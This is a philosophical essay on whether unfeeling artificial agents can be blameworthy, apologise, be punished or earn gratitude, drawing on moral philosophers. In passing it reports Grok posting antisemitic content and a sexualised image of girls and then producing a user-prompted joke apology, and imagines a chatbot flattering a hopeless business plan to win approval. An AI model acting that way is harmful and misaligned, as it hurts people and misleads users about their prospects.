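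*Responsiveness to moral reasons* involves noticing what is morally relevant, counting it for or against an action, and being able to change course because of it. A man walking home might notice that the quicker path would mean injuring a bystander, count that against it, and take the longer one. Véliz thinks responsiveness also requires feeling moved by the reason. Semler answers that people often act without feeling moved, or against what they feel moved to do, as when doing the right thing means overruling their own self-interest. Véliz also worries that a machine would follow only crude substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer who told it never to make people cry would have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and then more exceptions. But this objection applies to machines that follow fixed rules, which Semler's agent doesn't have to do.

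The disagreement is sharpest over *moral understanding*. Semler adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's account, which treats understanding as the abilities to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, give one in your own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these obviously requires experience. Having felt something similar doesn't guarantee understanding either, since a person who has been sad may still not understand depression. People who have never been refugees can understand why being one matters morally, and people understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though nobody knows what its suffering is like.

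Véliz could accept all these examples, because everyone in them has felt *something*. Semler recognises this and admits that the claim about agents with no experience is partly speculative, since no such agent with moral understanding exists yet. Companies don't settle the matter, because they contain people who feel. Semler therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a little experience is essential, who would have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt some pain should help with morality in general.

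People think it wrong to hurt an octopus because they suppose that it feels something like what they feel when they are hurt, however strange the octopus's version may be. An agent that had never felt anything might know that pain is bad only in the way that a tourist knows that a certain gesture is rude. But many wrongs, such as breaking a promise or taking more than one's share, can be understood without thinking about how anybody feels. An unfeeling agent might therefore understand fairness as well as anyone but cruelty rather badly, and so be responsible for some wrongs but not for others. Its poor understanding of cruelty would be a serious gap in a doctor, who deals with pain every day.

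### The argument from good consequences

Other philosophers have reached a conclusion like Semler's by a riskier route. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, calls it the Extension Argument and finds the full version in the work of Jaap Hage and Daniel Dennett. It has four premises:

1. Nothing that bears on responsibility distinguishes people from highly developed machines without experience. Hage's reason is that science explains physical events, including human actions, by other physical events, which leaves felt experience nothing to do.
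2. If so, we should decide whether to hold people and machines responsible by asking what good it does.
3. It could turn out that holding such machines responsible does good overall, for instance because they take the prospect of blame into account.
4. If holding a kind of being responsible does good overall, then beings of that kind are responsible.

It follows that machines without experience could turn out to be responsible.

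Bernáth raises two ethical objections. The first is that blame is at least a mild form of punishment, and nobody can punish a being that can't suffer. If you blamed a man who agreed that you had good reason to be angry and promised to do better, but felt nothing, Bernáth thinks you would wonder whether blaming him had any point, when you could simply have told him why his action was unacceptable. The second objection, which is close to Véliz's, is that a care robot might follow all the rules for treating people considerately without knowing why the rules are good, whereas people know from experience how much rudeness and indifference hurt.

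The man who feels nothing is a weaker example than Bernáth needs. Trying to make him feel guilty may be pointless, but he accepts that he should have acted differently, and he seems to be right. Semler similarly says that praising an unfeeling agent to make it happy would be out of place, but that the agent could still be praiseworthy if it helped a stranger because that was the right thing to do.

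Bernáth's objections to the reasoning itself are stronger. Supporters of the argument dismiss the widely shared moral intuition that experience matters to responsibility because they think science has undermined it. They then rely on more contested moral intuitions to show that consequences settle who is responsible. They could say that moral intuitions are generally reliable and that science refutes this one, but then the science would have to be extremely strong. Hage's reasoning would show equally well that experience doesn't exist, since physical explanations don't require it to exist any more than they require it to have effects. People know from their own case that experience exists, but when someone hits her finger with a hammer, it seems just as obvious to her that the pain makes her pull her hand away. And if there were no experience, there would be no pleasure or suffering to make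 one consequence better than another.

The third premise has a problem too, because nobody knows how to find out whether holding machines responsible would do good overall. Philosophers disagree even about whether holding people responsible does good overall.

These objections seem to me decisive against the Extension Argument, or at least against Hage's version, but Levy and Semler don't need its premises. Neither has to claim that experience has no effects in human beings. Pain may well be what makes people pull their hands away, but some other mechanism could have the same effect in a machine.

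Bernáth suggests that supporters instead try the Strawsonian argument that a community's practice determines who is responsible, so machines would be responsible if people spontaneously came to blame them. A familiar drawback of this argument is that the whole community could never be mistaken about who is responsible. Bernáth adds that people might be able to adopt a practice of blaming machines only if they also believed the machines were conscious.

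### Two taxi drivers

Bernáth defines responsibility in terms of a hostile kind of blame that includes at least a desire for the culprit to feel remorse. A machine might more easily meet a weaker standard. Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility, *attributability* and *accountability*. An action is attributable to someone if it shows something about them that merits moral assessment, such as cruelty. They are accountable for it if it also makes sense to hold them to moral demands and to resent them for falling short.

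*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) argues that some AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. It imagines Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. There is no room to drive round him, turning back would waste time, and nobody is watching, so Travis runs him over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi, does the same thing for the same reason. Travis is plainly ruthless, and according to the paper, so is Tesber.

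Their argument uses an account of blame by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this account, people have good will if they want what is right or good for its own sake, and they are to blame for an action if a lack of good will, or a desire for something wrong or bad, explains it. So Tesber can be to blame only if it can have desires, and on most theories of desire it can. If a desire is a disposition to do whatever seems likely to bring something about, Tesber wants profit. The same is true if a desire is a state with the function of producing such behaviour, because designers can give a machine a state with that function. Arpaly and Schroeder think that to want something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, and many AI systems learn this way. The only real difficulty comes from the view that desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure, and even then it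 is an open question whether such systems could feel.

Tesber's lack of a desire to avoid killing people must also *explain* what it did. Crops can fail because the rains didn't come, but not because aliens didn't bring eternal life to Earth. Either event would have saved the crops, but only the rains might easily have come. Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber might just as easily have had the missing desire, since its designers could have put it there. They don't blame toddlers or dogs, because toddlers and dogs could not have had that desire.

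If somebody could easily have given Tesber a better desire, that seems to be a reason to blame whoever didn't, rather than the car. Altehenger and colleagues allow that the designers may also be to blame, but argue that it makes no difference where a character comes from. Travis is ruthless even if a terrible childhood made him so. But he presumably knows that people consider it wrong to run a man over, whereas Tesber needn't have any moral concepts, which makes it a much simpler agent than Semler's. Altehenger and colleagues conclude only that it can be fitting to call Tesber ruthless and to disapprove of what it does. They don't claim that it deserves punishment or resentment, so a family that resents an artificial doctor is assuming more than they argue for.

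### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are the closest human case to an agent without feelings. They feel little guilt or empathy, but many people still blame them. They do feel pleasure and pain, although Véliz cites evidence that the more callous ones tolerate pain better. Philosophers mostly discuss an idealised psychopath, who is generally rational but can't see other people's pain as a reason to stop hurting them.

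*Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert, 2021) compares three views of the psychopath. Watson thinks he can be cruel but is not accountable for it, because he can't enter into the mutual recognition that moral demands presuppose. Talbert, like Scanlon and Angela Smith, thinks anyone capable of cruelty is accountable for it, so it is appropriate to resent the psychopath. Dana Nelkin thinks he can't even be cruel, because he can't recognise the moral claims that a cruel person disregards.

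Nelkin discusses Watson's imaginary creature Psychlops, whose only practical judgments are about getting tasty things to eat. If Psychlops eats someone, it is ferocious but not malicious. Watson thinks that psychopaths are different, because they live among other people and can deliberately set themselves against them. Nelkin doubts that this is enough for ill will, and compares the psychopath to a man who has no moral understanding but happens to enjoy seeing other people have a good time. He isn't kind, since he does nothing for their sake, so by the same reasoning the psychopath isn't cruel.

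Talbert replies that the cheerful man is close enough to kind. When a stranger does us a favour and says it was a pleasure, believing him doesn't make us appreciate it less. The psychopath is likewise close enough to cruel, because he weighs reasons much as other people do and treats his victim's suffering as no reason to stop. Talbert also points out that many ordinary wrongdoers don't think about morality at the time, though they could have seen that they were doing wrong. If cruelty requires someone to grasp a moral claim and not care, many thoughtless people will escape serious blame along with the psychopath.

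Véliz takes psychopaths as evidence that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. They can report what other people think is wrong, but they have no moral convictions of their own because they lack the emotions. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola compares them with autistic people. According to the research she relies on, psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but bad at sharing those feelings, while the reverse is true of autistic people. She concludes that moral agency depends on sharing feelings. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality well enough but be bad moral agents, or they may fail to be moral agents for some other reason, since many also govern themselves poorly.

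The idealised psychopath lacks both the feelings and the ability to treat other people's interests as reasons in their own right, and Nelkin excuses him because he lacks the ability. An unfeeling agent of Semler's kind would have that ability, so Nelkin's reason would not excuse the artificial doctor. Talbert blames even the psychopath, so he would seem to have little reason to excuse the doctor. According to Véliz, Levy has argued that psychopaths are not full moral agents. Levy's argument about zombies implies that a being with no feelings at all could be responsible. The two views are consistent because a zombie, unlike a psychopath, does everything that guilt makes people do.

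## Guilt, apology and punishment

Suppose a doctor carelessly prescribes ten times the right dose and her patient dies. She will probably feel guilty and may apologise to the family, and a court or medical board may punish her. An artificial doctor might be responsible for the same mistake, but it couldn't feel bad about it. How much that matters depends on how far guilt, apology and punishment rely on the wrongdoer feeling bad.

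### Guilt and its relatives

Guilt is about something a person did and takes to be wrong. Many people use "remorse" to mean the same thing, though a person feeling remorse thinks more about whoever was harmed and wishes to undo the harm. Shame is about what kind of person one is. A doctor who feels guilty about prescribing the wrong dose thinks about the mistake and wants to make amends. If she feels ashamed, she thinks she is a bad doctor and wants to hide. People can also be ashamed of things they didn't do, such as a brother's crime.

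Bernard Williams introduced the idea of *agent-regret* in his essay *Moral Luck* (1976). In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everybody who saw the accident regrets it, but only the driver feels agent-regret, because he was the one who did it. He may want to do something for the family although he owes them nothing. His friends will rightly tell him that he wasn't to blame, but Williams thought that people would have doubts about a driver who agreed too readily.

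A milder case suggests that part of this response doesn't depend on feeling. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) imagine someone who borrows a friend's car and parks it safely, where a passing car scrapes it. The borrower isn't at fault, but still owes the friend an explanation and some help with the police report. An agent could recognise and carry out those duties without feeling bad.

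Carlsson writes in *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt* that "if it doesn't hurt, it isn't guilt." A man who believes that he acted with ill will, but isn't pained by the thought, doesn't feel guilty. Even someone who enjoys feeling guilty has to suffer in order to enjoy the suffering. Remorse and shame also seem to require pain. Carlsson's *Self-Blame and Moral Responsibility* lists regret with these as an unpleasant form of self-blame, but regret doesn't have to hurt. People can regret selling a house because they now think that they should have kept it. An unfeeling agent could therefore regret its mistakes, and it might have functional guilt, but it couldn't have guilt in Carlsson's sense.

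### Deserving to feel guilty

Carlsson uses the pain of guilt to explain what it is to be blameworthy. Most people think it unfair to blame someone for what she couldn't control. The obvious explanation, that blame hurts, doesn't cover every case, because people can keep their resentment to themselves, and a wrongdoer who hears about it might not care.

Peter Graham and Pamela Hieronymi conclude that resentment only has to be accurate, not fair, just as fear of a tiger is accurate if the tiger is dangerous. In Graham's example, Sam is being tortured when Adam passes the window. Adam can't help Sam, but he smiles with delight, and he can no more control the smile than a blush. Graham thinks Sam's resentment is entirely appropriate.

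Carlsson replies that accuracy isn't enough to justify *expressing* blame, which often hurts. But being blameworthy can't mean deserving to hear other people's blame, because blame affects people differently. A bully may even feel proud when a victim protests. Suppose that John and Paul have committed the same crime and have no excuse, and that a scolding makes John miserable but hardly bothers Paul. Carlsson thinks they deserve to suffer equally, so the scolding itself can't be what they deserve.

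Guilt avoids both problems, because the wrongdoer is the one who feels it and it always hurts. Carlsson therefore proposes that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty. The idea comes from Randolph Clarke, who holds that people deserve to feel guilty because they are blameworthy. Carlsson reverses the explanation, so that deserving to feel guilty is what makes someone blameworthy.

The reversal affects whether the artificial doctor can be blameworthy. On Clarke's view, something other than deserved guilt makes an agent blameworthy. An unfeeling agent might meet that condition, and Clarke would then have to explain how it could deserve guilt or give up the claim that all blameworthy agents do. On Carlsson's view, an agent that can't deserve guilt isn't blameworthy. Nor is it an appropriate target of resentment, because Carlsson thinks resenting someone is appropriate only if that person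 deserves to feel guilty.

An agent might, though, deserve something it can't have. Paul deserves guilt that he may never feel, and a murderer who dies before his trial still deserved prison. Carlsson exempts people who can't recognise moral reasons, but the artificial doctor is assumed to recognise them. Still, Paul and the murderer could have got what they deserved, whereas the artificial doctor never could. It seems more natural to say that such an agent doesn't deserve guilt.

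This would exempt the artificial doctor only from the kind of blame at issue in debates about free will, which is the kind Carlsson analyses. Carlsson accepts that Scanlon and Sher, who explain blame without referring to guilt, capture important aspects of what people call blame. The family could still judge that the doctor had damaged its relationship with them, and stop trusting it.

### Zed's apology

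Madva imagines a man called Zed who is normal except for brief bouts of "inzombia". During a bout he has no conscious experience, but he carries on as usual and would deny that anything was wrong. Afterwards he knows what happened but can't recall any sights or feelings. One day Zed has a long-awaited talk with a close friend. His eyes fill with tears, his voice shakes, and he says that words can never express how sorry he is. The friend later learns that Zed was having a bout at the time. Madva suspects that the friend would feel cheated and might want to have the conversation again. Madva also doubts that Zed apologised at all.

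People who apologise usually admit that they did something wrong, take responsibility for it, promise to behave differently and express remorse. Zed's admission is true, and he makes it knowingly. He takes responsibility if he accepts the consequences, such as having to repay money. His promise is as good as anyone's, since he will remember it and can keep it. These three parts of an apology don't seem to require that he feel anything, but remorse does if it is painful by nature.

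Even here Zed's apology is better than Madva suggests. A woman who has resented her brother for ten years still resents him while she is asleep, and remorse can last in the same way. If Zed lay awake over the wrong last week and will do so again next week, he is sorry, and his words express that remorse even though he feels nothing as he speaks. A man might write a letter of apology in tears on Sunday and read it out flatly on Monday, and it would still be an apology. Zed's friend was therefore right that he was sorry and mistaken only about how he felt during the conversation.

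Now suppose a bout comes on whenever Zed thinks about what he did, so he has never felt sorry for it. An artificial doctor would always be in this position. I think Zed has still apologised, because someone who says "I apologise" through gritted teeth has apologised, even if insincerely, and Zed at least believes what he says. But his friend has more to complain about, having wanted the wrong to trouble Zed too. Gideon Rosen, whom Carlsson quotes, says that a wrongdoer who cheerfully promises to do better, without a hint of guilt, frustrates a desire implicit in resentment.

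People expect less feeling from an official apology than from a personal one. In 2008 the Australian prime minister, Kevin Rudd, apologised in parliament to the Indigenous people whom earlier governments had taken from their families as children. Many listeners hoped that he was moved, but the apology would have counted even if he was not. He spoke for a government that could put the wrong on record and change its policies, and critics complained that the government offered no compensation. If an artificial agent could apologise, its apology would probably be of this kind, relying on authority over what happened next rather than on remorse.

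### Grok's apologies

Two incidents involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, show the importance of that authority. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI's staff then posted an apology from Grok's account. They blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours, and said they had removed the faulty code and would publish Grok's new standing instructions. Whatever the staff felt, people who controlled the system admitted a fault and promised to correct it.

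On 28 December 2025 Grok produced a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. *Grok says 'Meesa so sorry' for sharing indecent images of young girls* (The London Economic, 2026) reports that another user had Grok write a "heartfelt apology note", in which it said that it deeply regretted the incident and that xAI was reviewing its safeguards. Somebody else then asked for the apology in the style of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*, and Grok replied, "Meesa so sorry, community!"

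Many news outlets, including local NBC and CBS stations, *Newsweek* and *The Guardian*, reported that Grok had apologised (Lorenz, 2026, *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*). xAI had answered reporters only with an automatic email reading "Legacy media lies", and by 6 January neither the company nor Musk had apologised. In *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, published in The Present Age, the journalist Parker Molloy complained that such headlines let xAI escape responsibility.

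Lorenz says that Grok can't apologise because chatbots don't think, feel, regret things or take responsibility. The lack of feeling is probably the smallest problem with Grok's apology. Grok wrote whatever apology a stranger asked for, and it defended what it had done in many other replies, so the apology wasn't a settled admission of anything. Grok also couldn't commit xAI to a review. A chatbot that felt terrible about the image, but had no more control than Grok over its own words or its maker's conduct, would hardly have apologised better.

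Responsibility eventually fell on people who could be held to account, though through lawsuits and arrests rather than an apology. Mike Masnick reported on the news site Techdirt that by July 2026 people were suing xAI over images that Grok had made without their consent. The police had arrested several users for making illegal images of children, and xAI was suing a user.

### Remorse letters in court

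Courts have to decide whether an offender is really sorry, because remorse can shorten a sentence. In February 2026 Tom Gilbert, a judge in Christchurch, New Zealand, sentenced a woman who had burned down the house she was renting and later bitten a police officer. She had sent letters of apology. According to Landymore's *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop*, Gilbert asked two AI tools to draft a letter expressing remorse to a judge, and concluded from the results that her letters were AI-generated "with tweaks around the edges". Her lawyer had asked for a 10% reduction for remorse, but Gilbert gave 5%, which he called reasonably generous.

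The Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters* reports that Gilbert started from 45 months and took off 15% for her guilty pleas, 20% for her background and mental health, and the 5% for remorse, which left 27 months. The remorse discount therefore shortened her sentence by a little over two months. Gilbert said he didn't think badly of her for using AI, since not everyone is good with words, and the prosecutor accepted that she might still be remorseful. The court also heard that she had offered to pay reparation but had saved nothing towards it since pleading guilty the previous March.

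Castanet's *Judge suspects Kelowna prolific offender used AI to write court apology* describes a Canadian case from around the same time. Justice Briana Hardwick suspected from the offender's grammar, punctuation and vocabulary that he had used AI, but she accepted that the sentiment was his own. She was much more troubled that he had promised to reform before and hadn't.

Both judges treated the apology as evidence of remorse, and AI makes that evidence weaker. A clumsy letter used to show that the offender had at least sat down and thought about the victim, but now the offender may only have typed a request. The savings and the broken promises are better evidence, but of whether an offender acts like someone who is sorry, and an unfeeling agent could act that way too. Functional guilt could in principle earn the same reduction in sentence if courts grant it only because remorseful people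 are less likely to reoffend, but not if the reduction recognises that the offender already feels the pain of what they did.

### The retribution gap

In 2016 Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argued that robots will increasingly cause harm for which people want to punish someone, though nobody deserves it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people want to punish that agent, or someone responsible for it, because they think the culprit deserves it. Many philosophers think this is the right attitude.
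2. As people use more robots, robots will cause more of these outcomes.
3. So people will want to punish the robots, or those who made or programmed them.
4. But neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it.
5. If people are looking for someone who deserves punishment and there is nobody, there is a *retribution gap*.
6. So the spread of robots will create a retribution gap.

For the first step, Danaher cites evidence that every human society punishes, and that people in experiments will punish rule-breakers even at a cost to themselves. They also tend to match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is, even when they say they favour deterrence. The second step doesn't assume that robots are dangerous, since even self-driving cars that are safer than any human driver will kill somebody if enough of them are on the road.

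Danaher intends the fourth step as a modest claim, because he accepts that some makers will deserve punishment. But the makers of a learning system often can't foresee what it will learn to do, so they neither intend the harm nor recklessly risk it. Any remaining blame is divided among a large team, so each member bears little of it. Danaher also doubts that the robots have real beliefs and intentions, or any sensitivity to moral reasons.

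Those doubts don't apply to Semler's artificial doctor, which is supposed to respond to moral reasons. If it knowingly let a patient die to save itself trouble, it could be culpable under the usual legal tests of intention, recklessness and gross negligence that Danaher relies on. The family would then have found the culprit, but there would still be a gap because nothing anyone did to the doctor would hurt it.

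Punishment may not have to hurt. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, notes that we fine corporations even though they are unlikely to respond in the right way. And if the artificial doctor had plans of its own, switching it off would frustrate them. Danaher observes, however, that after the 2008 financial crisis people weren't satisfied with fines for banks and wanted individual bankers punished. They would probably find switching off a machine even less satisfying.

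A strict retributivist can object to the fifth step that if nobody deserves punishment, it is not unjust that nobody is punished. Danaher accepts this but thinks the frustrated desire to punish is dangerous anyway. People may turn on a scapegoat, and manufacturers might even make robots look human so that the robots attract the blame. People may also lose confidence in the law and take revenge themselves. Danaher sees a possible benefit in that people might finally listen to opponents of retribution.

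Compensation is easier to arrange than punishment, because the law can make companies pay for harm that wasn't their fault, or an insurance fund can cover it. Punishing a company's managers the way military commanders are punished for their troops' crimes is riskier, because the managers may not have been able to control what happened. The Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for his troops' war crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about them. Putting a human doctor in charge just to have someone to punish would be unfair for the same reason, unless she actually controls the decisions.

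*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the desire for retribution itself with a debunking argument, which explains where an intuition comes from in a way that gives us no reason to trust it. If the argument works, the family's wish to see someone suffer deserves sympathy but isn't evidence that anyone ought to suffer.

### The vulnerability gap

Vallor and Vierkant think that discussions of responsibility for AI have concentrated on the wrong problem, the usual worry being that nobody can fully understand or control what a learning system does. People don't fully understand or control their own behaviour either, and often invent reasons for it afterwards, yet we still hold them responsible. Drawing on Victoria McGeer and Manuel Vargas, they say that this makes sense because responsibility is a skill rather than a fixed trait, and people acquire and maintain it through others'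 reactions to what they do.

The reactions work only on someone who is exposed to them. Vallor and Vierkant compare a clinician whose missed diagnosis leaves a patient permanently disabled with an automated system that makes the same error. The clinician may have no idea why she missed it, but she still has to answer to the patient, and her confidence, reputation, income and professional standing are at risk. The system has none of these to lose and can't feel shame. In their example, the medical professional who oversees it never meets patients and only checks a sample of its results. Vallor and Vierkant call this difference in exposure the *vulnerability gap*. It includes the people behind the machine, because so many of them each contribute a little that none of them faces the patient as the clinician does.

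They deny that it would be enough for machines to follow moral norms reliably. They think such a machine could be a useful tool for responsible people but couldn't become more responsible itself, because it understands neither the norms nor the reasons behind people's reactions. Again, this objection applies to the systems they had in mind, not to Semler's artificial doctor. If an agent understood the patient's complaint and changed its practice because of it, her claim would affect the agent in one important way, even if the complaint didn't hurt it.

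Much of what the clinician has at risk is practical rather than emotional. A hospital could require one named person to meet every patient the system harms, and make that person's career depend on how well the system performs. This would narrow the vulnerability gap without making the machine conscious, although it would be fair only if that person could change or stop the system. Conversely, a large hospital can shield a human doctor so well that an injured patient meets only the hospital's lawyers. The gap is a good reason to want someone who must answer the patient's complaint, but that person doesn't always have to be the one who made the diagnosis.

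### Whether anything is lost

The philosophers Altehenger and Menges deny that harm to a guilty party is good in itself. If they are right, an artificial doctor that admits its mistake, compensates the family and changes its practice has done everything worth doing, and its inability to suffer is an advantage.

McKenna (2019), in *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*, explains *basic desert* as the idea that a blameworthy person deserves blame just because of how she acted, whether or not blaming her does any good. Carlsson adds that she deserves the particular pain of recognising what she has done, rather than suffering in general. This is more attractive than wanting her to suffer in just any way, but it raises the question of why the recognition wouldn't be enough without the pain.

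Imagine a driver who injures a cyclist while texting. Before visiting her in hospital, he takes a pill that removes the pain of guilt but leaves his memory, his judgement of what he did and his resolve never to do it again. Most people in her position would mind. They could object to his choosing not to be troubled by what he had done to them, without thinking that his suffering would have been good in itself. An artificial doctor hasn't made that choice, and its lack of pain doesn't show that it is indifferent to the patient.

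So the reply seems right about punishment, in that it is no loss in itself if the artificial doctor can't suffer for its mistake. The reply is less convincing about the family, who may want the death to weigh on whoever caused it. They can want this without valuing suffering for its own sake, just as a widow can hope that her friends will grieve with her without wanting them to be unhappy. Human doctors can give the family this only if they are actually sorry, which some are not.

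## Gratitude and forgiveness

Most patients get better, and many of them want to thank somebody. A patient cured by an artificial doctor may want to as well, but whether she has anybody to thank depends on what gratitude is a response to.

### Being grateful to somebody

A bride may say she is grateful it didn't rain on her wedding day. She is glad about the weather, but she isn't grateful *to* anyone, as she would be to a neighbour who lent her a marquee in case it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* explains that philosophers increasingly reserve the word "gratitude" for gratitude to a benefactor, because being grateful *that* something happened seems to be no more than being glad about it or appreciating it. Gratitude to a benefactor includes some concern for her. If a stranger saves a man's life, and he is delighted to be alive but doesn't care what becomes of her,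 he isn't grateful to her.

Gratitude also differs from a debt. A lender can demand her money, and once the borrower has repaid it, he owes her nothing more. Someone who does a favour and then demands a return makes it more like a loan, and may lose her claim to gratitude. A guest who sends his hosts a cheque the morning after dinner to cover its cost hasn't been especially grateful, because he has treated their gift as something to be paid for.

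On the usual view, people owe gratitude to an agent who intentionally benefits them out of goodwill. Someone who tries hard to help but fails through bad luck still deserves thanks, but gratitude is harder to justify when the agent didn't intend to help. The philosopher Patrick Fitzgerald suggests that the Dalai Lama should perhaps be grateful to the Chinese government, because its persecution gave him a chance to become more virtuous. Tony Manela replies that the Dalai Lama should appreciate the opportunity but needn't be grateful to people who were trying to harm him.

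Nature doesn't seem to meet these conditions. Sean McAleer describes a prospector who finds gold on a mountain and says he is grateful to the mountain. Manela thinks it would be just as accurate to say he is glad he found the gold. But Karen Bardsley argues that gratitude to nature can be appropriate. In her view, gratitude requires only that something has benefited us in a way we didn't deserve, and that the benefit didn't come from an accidental or regrettable feature of it.

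A vending machine fails Bardsley's test because the customer has paid for the chocolate, and a second bar would drop only by accident. But a drinking fountain in a park passes, because its water is free and its purpose is to supply water. It still seems odd to owe the fountain anything. If a thirsty walker should be grateful to anyone, it is to whoever put the fountain there.

Suppose a care worker washes an old man every morning, as her job requires, but takes no interest in him. It seems he could still owe her gratitude, though some philosophers disagree because she is only doing her duty. A captured soldier who holds out under torture until her companions are safe is also only doing her duty, and they have good reason to be grateful. *The Concept of Gratitude in Philosophy and Psychology* reports survey evidence that ordinary speakers don't restrict gratitude to help that goes beyond duty.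 If the old man has less reason to be grateful than he might, it is because the care worker takes no interest in him.

Training an AI system to help people is unlike forcing someone to help at gunpoint, because training gives the system its aims, whereas a gunman makes people act against theirs. Parents also train their children to be kind, and people still thank the adults those children become. A better reason to doubt that people owe an AI system gratitude is that it gives up so little by helping. Some philosophers think gratitude requires the benefactor to make a sacrifice, though this would rule out gratitude to an all-powerful god. One answer is that even a god gives up the chance to help somebody else instead. A system that can talk to a million people at once hardly gives up even that, so people might owe it only a little gratitude. Whether they owe it any depends on whether it can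 have goodwill.

### Moral credit without feeling

Philosophers who write about companies face the same difficulty. In *Corporate Moral Credit*, Rozeboom asks when a company deserves moral credit for doing the right thing, meaning responses such as trust, appreciation and gratitude. After the Black Lives Matter protests, the software company Salesforce promised to double the number of Black employees in leadership and to spend $100 million on Black-owned businesses and suppliers. A cynic can agree that the promise was right but still give the company no credit, believing it was only protecting its revenue.

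Many philosophers think agents earn credit for an action by responding to the reasons that make it right, and a company could do that. Rozeboom thinks this isn't enough, and imagines two women, Charity and Carey. Charity loves helping people the way others love baking bread or playing football, but she doesn't particularly care about the people she helps. Carey doesn't especially enjoy helping, but she cares about the people she meets. Both help someone because that person is in need. Rozeboom thinks Carey deserves much more credit, because Charity sees the person only as an occasion to do what she enjoys. It is also partly luck that Charity's hobby does any good, and it would lead her astray if somebody needed to be left alone.

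This makes it harder for companies to earn credit, because of an argument that Rozeboom draws from Strawson's lecture:

1. Gratitude and similar responses look for goodwill, so an agent fully deserves moral credit only if it acts from attitudes of goodwill, such as respect or care.
2. Respect and care involve feelings.
3. Companies have no feelings.
4. So companies can't fully deserve moral credit.

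Rozeboom answers that goodwill matters to credit because it brings *direct concern*. An agent has direct concern for someone if it reliably takes that person into account for their own sake, whether or not they have anything to do with its other aims. If Charity came to have direct concern for the people she helps, she would have what earns Carey the credit. Respect and care produce direct concern through their role in an agent's reasoning, which doesn't have to include any feeling.

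Respecting someone, in this functional sense, means treating her decisions about her own life as decisive, setting aside most reasons for interfering, keeping track of how one's plans affect her, and giving her a say beforehand. Caring for someone means understanding what it is like for her to be in the situation one's actions create, watching for anything in it that might harm her, and wanting to remove it.

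A company can do these things by having rules that its staff reliably follow. The rules might require it to consult its contractors before making any policy about their personal social media, and to give their answers great weight. A dairy company's rules might require it to investigate whether a new cheese encourages people to overeat, and to refuse to sell it if so. The employees may follow these rules only to earn their bonuses, and the executives may have adopted them to reduce staff turnover. Rozeboom thinks the company can still have direct concern for people, even if nobody in it does.

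People feel more grateful to helpers who are visibly moved. Rozeboom's explanation is that warm feelings accompany direct concern in most people, so a lack of warmth suggests a lack of concern. In an agent that can't feel, a lack of warmth doesn't suggest a lack of concern.

One objection is that a company like this cares about people only while doing so is profitable, since its executives would drop the rules if they became expensive. Rozeboom thinks this applies the wrong standard, but it is still a reason to be wary of thanking companies. The objection is weaker for an artificial doctor, which has no executives inside it with other motives. Concern for its patients could be as basic to it as anything else, although its owners could still replace it with a less considerate one.

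The requirement to understand what a situation is like for someone is harder to meet. Rozeboom says that such understanding serves to supply information about a person's condition, and that a company can gather this like any other information. But an unfeeling doctor that has never been embarrassed may know that a patient dreads being examined in front of students and still misjudge how much that should count. Véliz would say that such a doctor can't understand at all. Respect is easier, because the doctor can ask the patient whether she minds and do as she says. So an unfeeling doctor could probably respect a patient as well as anyone, but it is less clear that it could care for her.

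Even a company that follows all these rules might only be mimicking respect. Rozeboom regards this as a general worry about defining mental states by what they do, and doesn't try to settle it. In *Corporate Sincerity*, Rozeboom (2025) gives a test that at least separates crude mimicry from something better. A company that expresses an attitude is sincere if the functioning of that attitude guides what it says or does. By a similar test, a chatbot that tells a man it wants the best for him is insincere if it also calls his hopeless business plan brilliant because its training rewarded pleasing people. The chatbot is then rather like Charity, except that it pursues approval.

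### Preferring a helper who cares

Anyone who thinks that caring must be felt has an argument for preferring human helpers:

1. Some help is valuable partly because the helper cares about the person.
2. Caring has to be felt.
3. So an unfeeling helper can't provide everything that makes such help valuable.
4. So people have a *pro tanto* reason to prefer a human being for this kind of help, provided that the human being would care.

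The proviso matters, because the cold care worker gives the old man no more of this value than a machine would.

The argument has little force in a rescue. A man drowning in a flooded river wants to get out of the water, and a robot can do that for him. He would have more reason for gratitude if a woman risked her life to save him, but that would not justify sending her into the flood. If she died saving him, his gratitude might consist mostly of grief. Manela argues in *Negative Feelings of Gratitude* that grateful feelings can be deeply painful when a benefactor suffers severely. The risks and sacrifices that call for the most gratitude are bad for the rescuer, which is a reason to send a robot instead.

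A nurse who changes a dressing is much like the rescuer, since what matters most is that the wound heals. Sitting up at night with a dying man is different, because her company is the help. Suppose she is so tired that she feels nothing, but she holds his hand and notices when his mouth is dry. He has as much reason to be grateful as on any other night, and perhaps more, because staying took effort. So the help doesn't depend on what she feels at that moment.

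But the nurse can still be sad about the dying man, and she may cry about him next week. On Manela's account, goodwill towards someone is a disposition to feel pleased when things go well for them and upset when they go badly. An artificial nurse could notice the man's dry mouth but would never be sad that he had died. Some dying people wouldn't mind that. If he wants someone to be sorry to lose him, though, he needs someone who can feel that, and even a perfect functional account of care won't give it to him. The argument therefore works for a small but important kind of help, in which people want to matter to whoever is with them.

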